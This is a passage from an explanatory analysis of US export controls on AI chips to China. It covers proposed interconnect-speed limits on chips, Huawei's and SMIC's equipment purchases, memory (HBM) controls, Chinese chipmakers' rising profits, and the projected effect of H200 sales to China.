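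The manufacturer would have to restrict ordinary network connections too. In the GPT-3-shaped example, communication for pipeline parallelism over links of 1 GB/s per chip would take about a third as long as computation, so sets of chips could still share a larger model. At a hundredth of that speed, communication would take more than 30 times as long as computation. Users' questions and answers need only a few kilobytes per second, but many operators also move intermediate results between chips while running a model.

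The strongest practical objection is that buyers would possess the chips and have a strong incentive to defeat the restriction. A determined developer might alter the software or hardware, and one successful method could work on many chips. Nvidia would have to design and test the protection before selling any chips with it, and replacing a failed chip would require a secure way to add its replacement to the set. Chinese buyers might also refuse such chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Huawei could offer chips without the restriction, although it can't yet make enough of them.

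### Tighter controls or more sales

Proposals for stricter controls mostly focus on chip production. Patel and colleagues found in 2024 that Huawei had bought $7.3 billion of foreign chipmaking equipment that year through a network of affiliated factories. Some of these factories stood next to restricted ones, and at SMIC an overhead track moved wafers between a restricted building and an unrestricted one. They recommended that regulators treat all Chinese factories as if they could share equipment. One option was to require a licence for equipment with any American content, instead of the existing 25% threshold. They thought this could stop Chinese expansion quickly, but warned that it would cause serious diplomatic problems because it would let the US government block sales by Dutch and Japanese companies.

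In 2025 SemiAnalysis added memory to its recommendations, calling for restrictions on CXMT and companies that package HBM, and for closer cooperation with South Korea to prevent smuggling. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Their estimate is good evidence that memory controls matter, though it depends on their high estimate of SMIC's capacity and on enough wafers being available for Ascend chips.

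Others expect controls to fail because they create demand for Chinese products. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an opinion article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, argues that Chinese chipmakers can reinvest their higher profits and become independent sooner. Demand for Chinese chips has grown. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. CXMT earned about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same period of 2025. Part of this growth comes from a worldwide memory shortage rather than export controls.

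Higher profits have not yet solved the technical problems. CXMT still has low HBM yields, and SMIC cannot buy the machines that would let it match TSMC. China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, and Blablová and Rahman note that a 2017 government plan identified hardware as a weakness in AI. Selling China more American chips would therefore probably not end its effort to build that industry, though it might reduce the money and experience Chinese chipmakers gain from domestic customers.

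The harm from allowing those sales would come sooner. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in one year. These would provide 3.4 times as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026, and their software is more mature. Developers could then build clusters larger than Colossus without replacing fast chips with several times as many slow ones.
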